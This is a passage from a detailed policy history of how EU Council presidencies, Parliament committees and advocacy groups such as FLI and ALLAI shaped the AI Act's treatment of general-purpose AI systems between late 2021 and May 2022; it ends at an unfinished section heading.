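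Kazim and colleagues also objected that the law itself never defined general-purpose AI. Only the recital described it, with a list of functions that ended in "etc." Because the list included audio and video generation, a program for making deepfakes might have qualified, although they did not think it should. Read literally, the article would have made a person who used a general-purpose video generator to make a deepfake the system's provider. The duty to label deepfakes fell on users, so that person would presumably have been both provider and user.

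The progress report for ministers' December meeting said that developers had limited influence over other companies' products and that whoever specified the purpose would count as the provider. It left out the fact that selling a general-purpose system would trigger no obligations, which the presidency told the working party plainly a week later. Ministers were due to take stock of Slovenia's work on 3 December, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU ministers to take stock of EU Council Presidency’s work*. By then the public could read both papers, which Statewatch had put online on 29 November, the day the compromise text went to delegations.

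### The CV-screening tool under Article 52a

The ten-person firm that sells a CV-screening tool built on GPT-3 gained nothing. It was the provider under the Commission's proposal, and it remained the provider under Article 52a because it had built a general-purpose system into a hiring product. It would still have had to document training data it had never seen. The recital now listed providers of general-purpose systems among those who should cooperate with downstream companies "as appropriate", but no article required them to, so the firm would still have had to get the information from OpenAI by contract.

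Recital 70a gave OpenAI certainty by stating that a model offered for any text task had no intended purpose. Under the proposal, someone could have argued that the company offering such a model also intended it for hiring. OpenAI could still have lost the exemption by advertising GPT-3 to recruiters, since it would then have been selling the system under its own name for a regulated purpose. Developers were therefore safest describing their products as vaguely as possible. This worsened the weakness of "intended purpose", because a developer that honestly named the likely uses of its model would take on duties that a less candid competitor avoided.

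The largest change was for the hospital that cancels its subscription and has an administrator paste CVs into GPT-3. Under the proposal, it was unclear whether this arrangement had a provider at all. The second paragraph of Article 52a covered anyone who "uses" a general-purpose system for a regulated purpose, so the hospital would have become the provider, with all the duties of a high-risk provider. A software firm might manage these duties with effort, but a hospital personnel department almost certainly could not, and many would not have known that pasting text into a website had made them the provider of a high-risk AI system. The hospital would have been responsible to the rejected nurse, even though it was the party least able to examine the model.

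The presidency's change also closed the gap only for general-purpose systems. If an employer took a product sold for ranking recipes and used it to rank job applicants, the gap remained, because such a product is not a general-purpose system and the presidency had not changed Article 28. Under that article, a customer became the provider only by changing the purpose of a system that was already high-risk.

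### Why Slovenia exempted them

The presidency described its new article as a clarification, which is largely true for the high-risk rules. The Commission had tied those rules to a system's intended purpose, so they did not readily apply to GPT-3, which had no specific one, and Slovakia had asked for this to be stated in writing. The same draft also excluded research and national security from the law and narrowed the definition of AI in response to similar requests, so the exemption looks like part of a general effort to settle what the law covered. But the article also exempted general-purpose systems from the bans and disclosure duties, for which the Commission's proposal had no such general exception. It also treated a hospital that used one of these systems for hiring as a provider, which the proposal had not clearly done.

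Developers of large models clearly benefited from the exemption, as two early commentaries noted. Malgieri and Tiani (2021), in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, expected more clarity and fewer burdens for developers, with a risk of gaps in protection. The law firm Sidley, in *EU Council Publishes Changes to Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal*, told businesses that general-purpose systems were outside the law. But this does not show that developers asked for the exemption. The business groups put more weight on the definition of AI, and according to Schyns, companies lobbied over general-purpose systems once the Council had taken up the subject.

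The rest of the draft does not seem to favor industry either. It extended the ban on social scoring to private companies and added insurance to the high-risk list. The exemption also left the whole burden with downstream companies, many of them the small European firms that ministers wanted to spare. Companies may have talked to officials in Madrid, Bratislava or Ljubljana that autumn without leaving a public record, but the Spanish and Slovak comments are enough to explain the article without such talks.

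There is little sign that Slovenia meant the article as a first step towards duties for developers. The presidency listed responsibilities along the value chain among the unresolved issues, but only broadly, and its term ended a month later. Still, the article made such duties easier to add, because it gave general-purpose systems a name, a description and their own title in the Act. Later drafters could change the rule and keep the category. The article also gave critics a specific text to oppose, and the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) opposed it the following May. The French presidency deleted Article 52a that same month, as Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) reported, but kept the recital. The Council of the EU (2022) moved the recital to the front of the law and rewrote it to introduce the new duties.

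## December 2021 to May 2022: the campaign against the exemption

Most of the organised opposition to Article 52a came in March 2022, about four months after Slovenia circulated it. By then, people worried about the long-term dangers of AI had discussed the article among themselves without agreeing that it was a bad idea.

### An early disagreement about the exemption

Soon after the Slovenian text came out, someone posted Article 52a on the Effective Altruism Forum and pointed out that a major government was considering rules for general AI for the first time. The forum serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of the movement's members think advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival.

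One commenter leaned in favour of the exemption, while conceding that it would leave developers of general AI basically unregulated. The commenter thought that the high-risk rules were the wrong way to regulate them, and that it was better to have no rules than unsuitable ones because legislators could still write good ones later. Another called the article double-edged, because companies could use it to avoid assessment of the systems that most needed it, but legislators could also use the new category to put duties on general-purpose systems without burdening other low-risk software. A third doubted that such a broad definition had much to do with controlling more powerful future AI.

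The most detailed reply called the exemption fairly reasonable, as long as developers had some limited duties. They would look for products that put their models to high-risk uses and report any that were missing from the EU's public database. Companies selling high-risk products would also have to build them on models that had been certified or had passed a lighter version of the conformity assessment.

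The first duty would help with the hospital that pastes CVs into GPT-3 from its own account. OpenAI would notice the CVs, find no registered hiring system and tell the authorities. The second would help the ten-person firm that sells a CV-screening tool, because OpenAI would need certification to keep such customers. OpenAI could meet both duties without predicting every use of GPT-3, but it would have to inspect what its customers send, including the nurses' CVs. A developer whose model people download and run on their own computers could not inspect what users send.

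### FLI's team in Brussels

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) shared the forum's concern about extreme risks but opposed the exemption. According to a NEWS.am summary of a Politico article, Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded FLI in 2014, and its backers included Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn of Skype. FLI opened its Brussels office in mid-2021, as talks on the AI Act were beginning.

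FLI's EU team had two members, Mark Brakel and Risto Uuk, when they answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum on 31 January 2022. In *AMA* (short for "ask me anything"), they said they were hiring a third. Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, led the advocacy. Uuk did policy research and had earlier worked on trustworthy AI for the European Commission.

They told the forum that they worked on the AI Act mainly with the EU institutions, and that their work with national capitals was mostly about autonomous weapons. But they had also "engaged with" Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands, France and a few other countries. They considered work in France, Czechia and Sweden important because these countries held the Council presidency or soon would.

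In autumn 2021, Estonia had asked for the law to cover general-purpose systems and used GPT-3 as its example, as FLI had done that August. Estonia may have taken the example from FLI, but GPT-3 was also the obvious choice. Brakel and Uuk did not say when they spoke to Estonian officials or what they asked for.

### Two draft opinions in Parliament

The Parliament was working on the proposal at the same time as the Council. Its committees for the internal market and for civil liberties led the work jointly, and other committees wrote opinions to advise them. In each committee, a member called the rapporteur writes the first draft, which the other members can amend.

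Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party group, was the rapporteur for the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022), dated 2 March. Later that month, FLI wrote that Voss had suggested "a version" of its own recommendation on general-purpose systems. FLI wanted the law to cover these systems by default and their creators to share responsibility for their safety.

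This could mean that Voss had taken up FLI's idea. Voss's office thought well of FLI. Kai Zenner, Voss's digital policy adviser, later described its staff as pragmatic and knowledgeable about law and technology, if "sometimes a bit too worried about technology", NEWS.am reported. But FLI also borrowed from Voss. It adopted his addition of the word "significant" in its amendment to the ban on manipulative systems, though it recommended against another of his changes, which would have limited the ban to systems with the objective of distorting behaviour. FLI's acknowledgement therefore shows that the two had similar ideas, but not who had the idea first.

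The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), by Voss's EPP colleague Eva Maydell, followed on 3 March. FLI said it included a version of another FLI recommendation, on monitoring. Under the proposal, an AI Board of national regulators would advise the Commission. FLI wanted the board to also track new technology, the effects on small companies, and how well existing rules worked for general-purpose systems. Such monitoring might have led to better rules later, but it would not have imposed duties on OpenAI or given the ten-person firm a right to information.

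Maydell also called for responsibility along the value chain, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Striking the right balance on Artificial Intelligence*. Cornelia Kutterer, who handled European government affairs at Microsoft, welcomed the opinion. The opinion also covered support for start-ups and an exemption for research, so Kutterer's approval is weak evidence of what Microsoft thought about general-purpose AI. The European Parliament's industry committee adopted the *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022) only on 14 June, a month after the French presidency circulated its text in the Council.

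### ALLAI's argument about small companies

ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, published a paper on the law's scope in March 2022. ALLAI argued in its summary, *AIA in-depth*, that the exclusions made the law less effective at protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and that legislators should reconsider them.

The paper's argument about business probably had more influence on other campaigners. As the Future of Life Institute summarised it in May, an exemption for developers leaves the high-risk duties with the companies that build on their models. These companies may be too small to fulfil the duties, and some duties may be technically impossible for them because they cannot inspect the model. Help from the developer would not fully solve this, since the companies would still depend on the developer and be responsible for any damage. Small companies might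 then avoid general-purpose systems, leaving the developers with even more of the market.

ALLAI argued that the exemption would stifle innovation. This argument suited the Council, where ministers had asked in October 2021 for more work on the burden on small companies. A government that cared about its own start-ups could find it persuasive even if it did not want stricter regulation of AI.

A year later, after ChatGPT's release, ALLAI's president, Catelijne Muller, set out the technical side of the argument in *General Purpose AI* (2023). Muller went through the high-risk requirements one by one and concluded that developers could meet nearly all of them, and that only developers could meet some. If developers did not build in ways to record a model's operation, make its output interpretable or let people oversee it, their customers probably could not add these later. If a model's training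 data was unsuitable for a particular use, such as detecting tumours, the developer could at least tell customers so.

Muller seems to have overstated this for some of the requirements. The ten-person firm can keep its own logs and let recruiters overrule the scores without OpenAI's help, although it cannot record or explain what happens inside the model. The argument is much stronger for the requirements on training data.

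ALLAI proposed classifying systems by "reasonably foreseeable use" as well as intended purpose. If a developer could reasonably foresee that people would use its system for hiring, the system would be high-risk. Estonia had proposed much the same test in autumn 2021. Muller accepted that general-purpose systems might then always have to meet the high-risk requirements, even when people used them for harmless tasks, and thought this would improve the systems' quality.

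This was a large concession, because the Commission had designed the law to leave harmless uses alone. Under ALLAI's test, a company using GPT-3 to sort recipes would be using a model that its developer had to treat as high-risk, and would probably pay some of the cost. The developer would have to do the documentation and security work only once, however many customers it had, but it would have to judge accuracy separately for each foreseeable use.

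### FLI's March paper

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its next paper, *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), in March as well. The paper dealt with general-purpose systems first, before manipulation, whistleblowers and other subjects. FLI repeated ALLAI's argument about small companies and credited ALLAI, so the two papers are not independent judgements.

FLI's main new argument was that a single flaw could affect many products. It had already cited GPT-3's association of Muslims with violence in August 2021. Now it described how such a bias could pass from one model into news articles, teaching materials and chatbots, where small companies might discover it only by experimenting.

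FLI also argued that developers were best placed to test their systems and to foresee how people would use and misuse them. The claim about testing is fairly convincing, since the developer has the model, the data and the engineers. The claim about foreseeing use is more doubtful. OpenAI could guess that some employers would use GPT-3 to read CVs, but the ten-person firm knows that a hospital is using its tool to shortlist nurses, and can compare the scores with the hospital's own decisions. FLI partly allowed for this, acknowledging that developers could not foresee every use and wanting the law to treat both the original developer and the companies adapting its system as providers.

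FLI also wrote that the creators of these systems were almost exclusively large multinationals with headquarters in the US or China, while European companies would build the systems into products. The exemption would therefore have made European firms responsible for defects in mainly American systems. This was a persuasive point to make to European officials, but it doesn't show which company can best prevent a given harm. The ten-person firm would have had the same problem if a French company had trained GPT-3.

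FLI attached draft articles that went well beyond deleting the exemption. Its central demand was that general-purpose systems meet Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and that an outside body check them before sale. The Commission's proposal would have let the provider of a hiring tool carry out its own conformity assessment, so FLI's draft would have put a general language model through a stricter procedure than a hiring tool. FLI argued that one thorough check of the model would save work for the hundreds of companies using it.

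Article 15 was also hard to apply to a model like GPT-3, because it required a level of accuracy appropriate to a system's intended purpose. An outside body could test whether GPT-3 withstood cyberattacks, but it would have had to choose the tasks before it could judge whether the model was accurate enough.

### The hearing of 21 March

The two lead committees held a public hearing on the AI Act on 21 March. It was FLI's first appearance at the European Parliament, according to the *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022). Tegmark spoke by video link and told the members that the draft was clearly not future-proof. He wanted general-purpose systems to comply with Article 15.

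Tegmark compared European firms to an aircraft company that buys an engine, may not look inside it or learn how it works, and is solely liable if the plane crashes. Science Times' *Artificial Intelligence Act in Europe Have Fails to Consider Powerful AI Systems* (2022) reported the comparison, although it wrongly attributed GPT-3 to Google. The comparison shows how little the customer knows, but an engine maker knows that its product will go into an aircraft and can test it for that, whereas OpenAI did not know what its customers would build.

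Muller's comparison with chemicals dealt better with this difference. A chemical manufacturer may not know what customers will use its product for, but Muller argued that it still has responsibilities and can be liable. ALLAI's *Catelijne speaks at European Parliament on AI Act* recounts that Muller also pointed to REACH, the EU's chemicals law, during questions. REACH makes manufacturers assess the hazards of their substances and pass safety information to their customers, who can tell the manufacturers about new uses. A similar rule for AI would have given the ten-person firm a right to information without requiring OpenAI to predict every use.

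Other speakers supported the objection. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, said the law assumed one system, one type of risk and one user, which was not how companies would build AI products. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said many AI researchers found the exemption "puzzling". He thought it made sense to assess accuracy and fairness at the source, the large vendor, rather than at many smaller European companies.

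The agreement was probably less complete than Jones suggested. Jones wrote that Sarah Chander of the digital-rights network EDRi "concurred" with Russell, but the remark Jones quoted is about organisations that deploy high-risk AI. Chander wanted them to publish an assessment of the AI's effect on fundamental rights before each use. This is compatible with duties on developers, but it would add to the burden on deployers such as the hospital. The minutes, published by the European Parliament (2022), also list a speaker from Bitkom, a German association of digital companies, whose views Jones did not report.

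Brando Benifei, of the internal market committee, and Dragoș Tudorache, of the civil liberties committee, led Parliament's work. Tudorache told the hearing that the law should be "truly horizontal" (applying to all sectors), with "as few exclusions as possible". Jones took this as apparent support for Muller and Renda.

### The rapporteurs' draft report

A month later, Benifei and Tudorache presented the European Parliament's *Draft Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2022), dated 20 April. This first draft of Parliament's position contained no amendments on general-purpose AI, as Open Future noted. The hearing had not yet persuaded the rapporteurs to propose duties for developers.

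But the omission is consistent with Tudorache's remark about exclusions. The rapporteurs were amending the Commission's proposal, and the exemption, Article 52a, existed only in the Council's draft. Parliament therefore had nothing to delete, and it kept the Commission's treatment of general-purpose systems by not proposing a change.

FLI kept talking to members. On 28 April, the EPP group, to which both Voss and Maydell belonged, held its own hearing on AI. According to *EU* (2022), from the software trade association BSA, Brakel sat on a panel with a BSA representative. In Parliament, FLI had a sympathetic reference in one committee's draft opinion and several opportunities to speak, but nothing in the main text.

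### FLI's May paper and extreme risks

In May, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a paper solely about general-purpose systems. FLI wrote that several governments had commented on Article 52a, and that the French presidency was reviewing their comments and considering moving the article to 4a, near the front of the law. The paper's date gives only the month, but FLI probably wrote this before France circulated its draft on 13 May. FLI evidently knew something about the presidency's plans, which it may have learned from any of the governments or from someone else in Brussels.

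Besides anti-Muslim bias, the paper cited language models that had produced extremist content and revealed personal data from their training text, and a chatbot built on GPT-3 that had told someone to commit suicide. Science Times described the suicide reply as the result of an experiment, so it is evidence of potential harm more than of actual harm. FLI also stressed that these systems surprised their own developers. GPT-3, for example, had unexpectedly become able to write simple computer programs.

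FLI, still relying on ALLAI, warned that exempting developers could cut small European companies off from the best systems and put Europe at a disadvantage against the US and China. But duties on developers could have the same effect if they led an American company to stop selling in Europe. FLI did not discuss this possibility in the paper, although it proposed requiring an outside assessment before any general-purpose system could go on sale.

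Neither the May paper nor the chapter on general-purpose systems in FLI's March paper mentions human extinction, loss of control over AI, or any other danger on that scale. FLI came closest in its March recommendation on the AI Board, where it observed that GPT-3 had unexpectedly become able to do calculations once it grew beyond a certain size. FLI expected larger systems to perform other "unexpected and potentially risky tasks" but did not say what these might be.

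FLI described itself somewhat differently to different audiences. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Brakel and Uuk gave one of its two European priorities as reducing "the (existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence". On the *About us* page of its public website about the AI Act, FLI gave the corresponding priority as promoting the beneficial development of AI. It also said there that it works to reduce "large-scale, extreme risks", so it was hardly hiding its concerns. But officials who read only its papers on general-purpose systems would have found arguments about bias, safety and fairness to European companies.

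Part of the reason was probably tactical. Brakel and Uuk told the forum that many European academics and policymakers did not think much about the long-term implications of AI. Their more principled reason was that people who worried about bias and discrimination could also worry about general-purpose systems, because wider use could make these problems worse. FLI had backed a joint statement on the AI Act by EDRi that dealt with discrimination and fairness. The same rules could serve both concerns, since a developer that has to test its model before sale may discover dangerous abilities as well as bias. Still, tests for accuracy and cybersecurity are not designed to find dangerous abilities, and FLI did not ask for tests of those abilities.

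### The article in Euractiv

Uuk next made the case in the Brussels news outlet Euractiv, with Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022) began with a large language model that Meta had recently released to researchers. Meta admitted that the model was prone to toxic language and harmful stereotypes, but Shrishak and Uuk wrote that the planned law would place all responsibility for the safety of such systems on users.

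The Future of Life Institute wanted the law to treat developers of general-purpose systems as providers and companies using the systems for specific applications as users, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's op-ed on GPAI* (2022). It also criticised the draft report by Benifei and Tudorache for not making this clear.

This division was simpler than the one FLI had proposed in March and May, which would have let several companies count as providers of the same system. If the law treated the ten-person firm only as a user, OpenAI would be responsible for a hiring tool it had not designed. The firm would also avoid provider duties that it could perform better than OpenAI, such as comparing the scores of men and women on real CVs. The solution in FLI's papers was better, although a newspaper article leaves little room for a second category of provider.

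The article, which Open Future recorded on 30 May, came out after France circulated its draft of 13 May, so it cannot have caused the French change. Shrishak and Uuk were still criticising the Slovenian text, so they either had not seen the French one or had finished writing before it circulated. FLI's March paper came out at least six weeks before the French draft, early enough for the drafters to have read it.

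## May 2022: the French text that put duties on general-purpose systems

The French presidency redrafted most of the law in instalments from January 2022 and dealt with general-purpose systems last. On 13 May it sent governments a seven-page paper on the subject, the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022). The paper replaced Article 52a, the Slovenian exemption, with Articles 4a, 4b and 4c. These would have required developers of general-purpose systems to meet some of the high-risk requirements before selling in the EU. Small and medium-sized developers were exempt, and so were developers who ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions.

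### The definition

Article 3(1b) defined a general-purpose system as one "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions", such as image recognition, speech recognition and translation. These examples came from the Slovenian text. Such a system could be open source, and it could be used in many contexts and built into many other systems. Slovenia had described general-purpose AI only in a recital, so the French definition was the first to appear in the articles.

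The definition was broad. A speech-recognition service like those cloud companies had sold for years would probably have qualified, even though it does only one thing, because the definition listed speech recognition. The clause about many contexts hardly narrowed the definition, since it described what a general-purpose system "may" do and set no minimum.

The word "intended" gave providers some control over how the law classified their products. Under the French text, a provider could intend a system to perform general functions, so GPT-3, which OpenAI sold for any text task, clearly met the definition. But a company that trained an equally capable model and sold it only as a customer-service chatbot could argue that it intended one specific use. Its model would then fall outside the new articles. It would also fall outside the high-risk chapter, because Annex III did not list customer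 service.

### The duties in Article 4b

Article 4a made clear that the bans and the disclosure duties applied to general-purpose systems, which the Slovenian text had exempted from both. Beyond that, these systems had to comply only with Article 4b. These rules applied even if the developer sold a pre-trained model and left the fine-tuning to the customer.

Article 4b covered general-purpose systems that "may be used" as high-risk systems or as components of them. Estonia and ALLAI had wanted the law to cover uses that a developer could reasonably foresee, but the French wording required only that a high-risk use be possible. A language model that can summarise a film can also rank job applicants, even if badly, so Article 4b in principle covered practically every large language model.

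Such a system had to meet these requirements from the high-risk chapter:

- Article 9: a process for identifying and reducing risks.
- Article 10: standards for training data, including checks for bias.
- Article 11: technical documentation.
- Article 13, in part: instructions for use that describe the system's capabilities, limits, planned changes and expected lifetime.
- Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

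France left out Article 12, on automatic logs, and Article 14, on human oversight. It also left out the first paragraph of Article 13, which requires high-risk systems to be designed so that users can interpret their output. The paper gave no reason for these omissions. Perhaps the drafters thought that logs and oversight belong to the finished product. The ten-person firm with the CV-screening tool, for example, designs the screen on which a recruiter can overrule a score. But Catelijne Muller of ALLAI later doubted that customers could add such features themselves.

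The French text also kept Article 13's requirement that the instructions describe the human oversight measures under Article 14. Developers therefore seemingly had to describe measures that they had no duty to provide, although under another clause readers were to ignore references to requirements outside Article 4b.

The high-risk requirements assumed that a system had an intended purpose, which GPT-3 did not. France solved this by having readers replace each mention of the intended purpose with the system's possible use as a high-risk system or as a component of one. The requirements now made sense for GPT-3, but it was much harder to say when OpenAI had met them. Article 15 required accuracy appropriate to the purpose, so OpenAI would have had to consider hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, asylum decisions and every other use in Annex III, and the tolerable error rate may differ from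 one use to another.

Article 4b softened these duties. It required regulators to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a developer presumably did not have to run tests that nobody yet knew how to design. The French presidency had also weakened the underlying requirements for all providers. According to the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2022), which the presidency finished on 16 May, providers had to address only those risks from a system's development that they could reduce by reasonable and realistic measures. The presidency had also made the rules on data quality less strict.

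Article 4b added administrative duties. A developer had to put its name on the system, register it in the EU database, attach the CE mark, sign a declaration of conformity, monitor the system after sale and correct it if it did not comply. A developer outside the EU would generally have needed a representative inside it. National authorities could ask for the technical documentation for ten years after the system went on sale. The list did not include the duties to report serious incidents and to run a quality management system.

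The second omission was in the conformity assessment, which developers would carry out themselves through internal control, as the Commission had proposed for most high-risk systems. Normally, a provider verifies its quality management system, examines the technical documentation, and confirms that the design process and the monitoring after sale match that documentation. France dropped the quality management check for general-purpose systems.

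In a letter to parliament on 20 May, the Dutch economics minister explained why that step mattered, though without mentioning general-purpose AI (Adriaansens, 2022, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*). The minister wrote that a provider assessing its own product needs a sound quality system, checked by a supervisor, to ensure that it does the assessment properly. Under the French text, a ten-person firm selling a hiring tool needed such a system to assess itself, but the developer of the model behind the tool did not.

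Finally, developers had to cooperate with companies that used their systems for high-risk purposes and give them the "necessary information" to comply. The Commission and Slovenia had asked for cooperation only in recitals, so this was the first binding duty to cooperate. However, the cooperation had to preserve intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets "as appropriate".

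### The exceptions

Under Article 4c, none of these duties applied if the provider had "explicitly excluded any high-risk uses" in the instructions or other information supplied with the system. The exclusion had to be made in good faith, and it was not justified if the provider had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system. A provider that detected "statistically significant trends of market misuse", or was told of them, had to take all necessary measures to prevent further misuse.

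It is unclear how much effect Article 4b would have had with this exception. A strict regulator could have refused the exception to every popular model, because a developer with thousands of customers has good reason to expect that some will ignore the instructions. But if regulators had accepted a sentence in the manual as proof of good faith, almost any developer could have avoided the duties. The scope of the exclusion was also uncertain. "Any high-risk uses" presumably meant all of them, but a developer who had ruled out only asylum decisions could have tried to argue that this was enough.

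Article 4c also gave developers a reason not to look closely at what their customers were doing. A developer that found hiring tools among its customers' products would have had more trouble claiming the exception than one that had not looked. The article's last paragraph applied once a provider knew about widespread misuse, but it did not require anyone to search for it.

A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Act Trilogues* (2023) called exceptions of this type loopholes that would let some of the world's largest and best-resourced companies avoid regulation by declaring that nobody should use their systems for high-risk purposes. That fairly describes the lenient reading, but on the strict reading the exception would have been nearly useless to those companies, since they know the most about misuse.

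A much simpler exemption, in Article 55a, freed small and medium-sized enterprises from Article 4b entirely. The EU's standard definition covers companies with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. The exemption applied to a company of that size however widely its model was used, so a start-up of a hundred people could have trained a language model and sold it to hundreds of other companies without owing them any information about it.

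This favoured small companies that developed general-purpose systems over small companies that built high-risk products on them. The second group got lighter documentation rules and lower penalties, but still had to meet the high-risk requirements. This group's only full exemption was from the duty to have a quality management system, and it applied only to micro-enterprises, which have fewer than ten staff. The firm with the CV-screening tool has ten, so it would not have qualified.

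### The CV-screening tool under the French text

If OpenAI had been too large for the exemption and had not ruled out high-risk uses, it would have had to treat hiring as a possible use of GPT-3, examine the training data for bias, test the model's accuracy, and document all of this before offering the model in the EU. The ten-person firm would still have been the provider of the hiring tool and responsible for its own assessment, but OpenAI would have had to give the firm the information it needed.

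This would have helped the firm most with training data, because OpenAI itself would have had to meet Article 10 and give the firm the information it needed. OpenAI could still have claimed that the composition of its training data was a trade secret, and the words "as appropriate" left it unclear whether that claim would succeed. The text also did not expressly require OpenAI to warn the firm before changing the model behind the API, though a court might have counted such a warning as necessary information.

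In October 2022, Belgium backed a Danish proposal to resolve the conflict over secrecy, according to the Council of the EU's *BE comments on second part of third compromise proposal on AIA* (2022). If the developer could not share information without revealing secrets, the firm could have relied on the developer's own conformity assessment by referring to the entry in the EU database. Only the authorities would have seen the sensitive material.

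If OpenAI had ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions and a regulator had accepted this, none of Article 4b would have applied, not even the duty to cooperate. The firm would have remained responsible for its tool with no right to information, much as under the Slovenian text. It would also have been using GPT-3 against OpenAI's instructions. If enough companies did the same, OpenAI would have had to stop them, and the firm could have lost access to GPT-3, which would at least have protected job applicants from a tool that nobody could properly check.

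It is harder to tell whether the hospital that pastes CVs into GPT-3 from its own account would have counted as a provider. Slovenia had made anyone in the hospital's position the provider, but France deleted that rule along with the rest of Article 52a. The new articles referred to "other providers" who put a general-purpose system into service for a high-risk use, but didn't define who became one. That depended on another part of the law, where the presidency said it had clarified when other companies take on a provider's responsibilities.

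Either way, if Article 4b applied, the rejected nurse would have been somewhat better off than before, because OpenAI would have had to consider GPT-3's use in hiring. If OpenAI had excluded high-risk uses, she would have had much less protection, since one administrator in one hospital is not a statistically significant trend.

### The presidency's reason

The presidency said it wanted a better balance of duties between providers of general-purpose systems and providers of high-risk systems that might use them. It promised a fair distribution of responsibilities and a level playing field along the whole value chain. The new recital 12aa gave the same reason and added that the "peculiar nature" of general-purpose systems called for proportionate and tailored requirements.

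Slovenia's recital had started from much the same aim, to clarify the roles of the people who help develop an AI system, but had reached the opposite rule. Slovenia concluded that developers should have no duties because they had no specific purpose for the system, while France concluded that developers and their customers should each do part of the work. The French paper did not explain what had changed since November. It cited no accident, study or particular product, and it did not mention biased language models or FLI's other examples.

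The presidency based its reasoning on fairness between companies, which helps explain why the text moved some tasks to the developer, protected its trade secrets and exempted small developers. A presidency worried mainly about dangerous models would probably not have exempted a developer for having few employees.

The idea of two providers with separate duties addressed a weakness in the Commission's proposal. Engler and Renda (2022), writing for the think tank CEPS that September, criticised the proposal for assuming a linear value chain, in which one company puts a system on the market and is responsible for it. They described seven different arrangements. The French text worked best for the simplest case, with one developer and one company selling a finished product. A third company between them, such as one that fine-tuned GPT-3 into a general legal model and sold that to others, might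 also have become a provider of general-purpose AI. The text had no rule for how that company and OpenAI would divide the compliance work.

Governments had several chances to influence the change. The working party examined the Slovenian text in detail on 11 January. On 24 March, the presidency asked for written comments on Articles 40 to 55a, which included Article 52a. Those comments would be the best evidence of what France was responding to, but the progress report mentions governments' comments only in general terms and does not link any of them to the new articles.

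### The meeting of 17 May

The Council of the EU's *Convocation et ordre du jour provisoire* (2022), the agenda for the meeting, went out on 12 May, the day before the French paper, which it listed as still to come. Officials were to discuss digital identity and an international telecommunications conference first, then spend the rest of the morning and the afternoon on the new AI articles.

The only published account of what governments said comes from minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained and Schyns described in 2023. The French proposal caused considerable debate, with some governments welcoming it and others wanting general-purpose AI to "not be covered by the regulation". The Commission now supported defining these systems and including them in the law. Schyns requested documents from the Commission and through Sweden's representation in Brussels, so the minutes may be one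 participant's notes rather than a record approved by all the governments.

Schyns does not name the governments on either side, and other records don't identify them. Estonia had asked in autumn 2021 for the Act to cover general-purpose systems, while Spain and Slovakia had made comments closer to the Slovenian exemption. We can't safely infer from these comments which side each government later took, because all three wrote before either presidency had drafted anything on the subject. Spain, for example, had wanted to spare developers from predicting every misuse, and the exception in Article 4c might have satisfied it.

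In October, Belgium and Denmark sought to amend the duties rather than delete them, so they were willing to work with the rules by then. This does not establish what either said in May, when the text was four days old and many officials may have had no instructions from their capitals.

The Dutch government's regular reports to its parliament do not help here. Three days after the meeting, Adriaansens wrote that the government could agree with the French progress report. The letter described disagreements over the definition of AI and the high-risk list, but did not mention general-purpose systems. The ministers' meeting on 3 June seems to have been similar. *Verslag formele Telecomraad 3 juni 2022* (Adriaansens and van Huffelen, 2022) records that governments discussed innovation, supervision, small companies and the breadth of the AI definition.

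Neither presidency treated general-purpose AI as one of the main unresolved problems. The French progress report named five outstanding issues, including the definition of AI and the rules for police, but not general-purpose AI. This omission is weak evidence of agreement, because the presidency finished the report on 16 May, the day before a meeting that the report lists among those at which governments had already discussed the presidency's drafts.

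The incoming Czech presidency's choice of topics is better evidence, because it came a month after the meeting and took governments' comments into account. The Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), dated 17 June, asked governments to choose between options on four issues: the definition of AI, the high-risk rules, enforcement and national security. General-purpose AI was not among them. This may be because the French articles had few opponents, or because the Czech officials thought the subject needed more drafting before governments could choose. The minutes show that there was a split, but not how large it was.

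### The Commission's change of position

The Commission had earlier seen no need to define general-purpose AI, because the law regulated only high-risk uses. Its support for the French approach was therefore a change of position, but it seems not to have explained this publicly. The agenda for 17 May listed no Commission paper on AI alongside the French text. On 3 June, Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, congratulated the presidency on its progress. According to Adriaansens and van Huffelen, he spoke about a single law for all sectors, consistency with data protection law and European competitiveness. The Dutch record contains nothing from him on general-purpose systems.

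One possible explanation is that the Commission did not have to give up much. The French text still linked the duties to high-risk uses, though it counted possible uses as well as intended ones, and it kept self-assessment. An official who believed the law should regulate only high-risk uses could have seen Article 4b as a way to apply that principle when two companies each hold part of the necessary knowledge.

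The Commission's alternatives had also changed. In 2021, it could defend a proposal that did not mention general-purpose AI, but after November the Council had a text that expressly exempted it, even from the bans. To leave general-purpose AI out of the text again, the Commission would have had to persuade governments to drop a category they had already discussed. If the choice was between an exemption and some duties, the Commission may have preferred the duties, which came closer to the aims of its proposal.

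Commission officials may even have helped write the French text, since presidencies often consult them. That would help explain the support on 17 May, but no released document shows that they did. Pressure from large technology companies is a less likely cause of this particular change. Schyns reports that Google complained to the Commission that the French proposal "completely shifts the burden" to providers of general-purpose AI.

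### Comparison with FLI's draft

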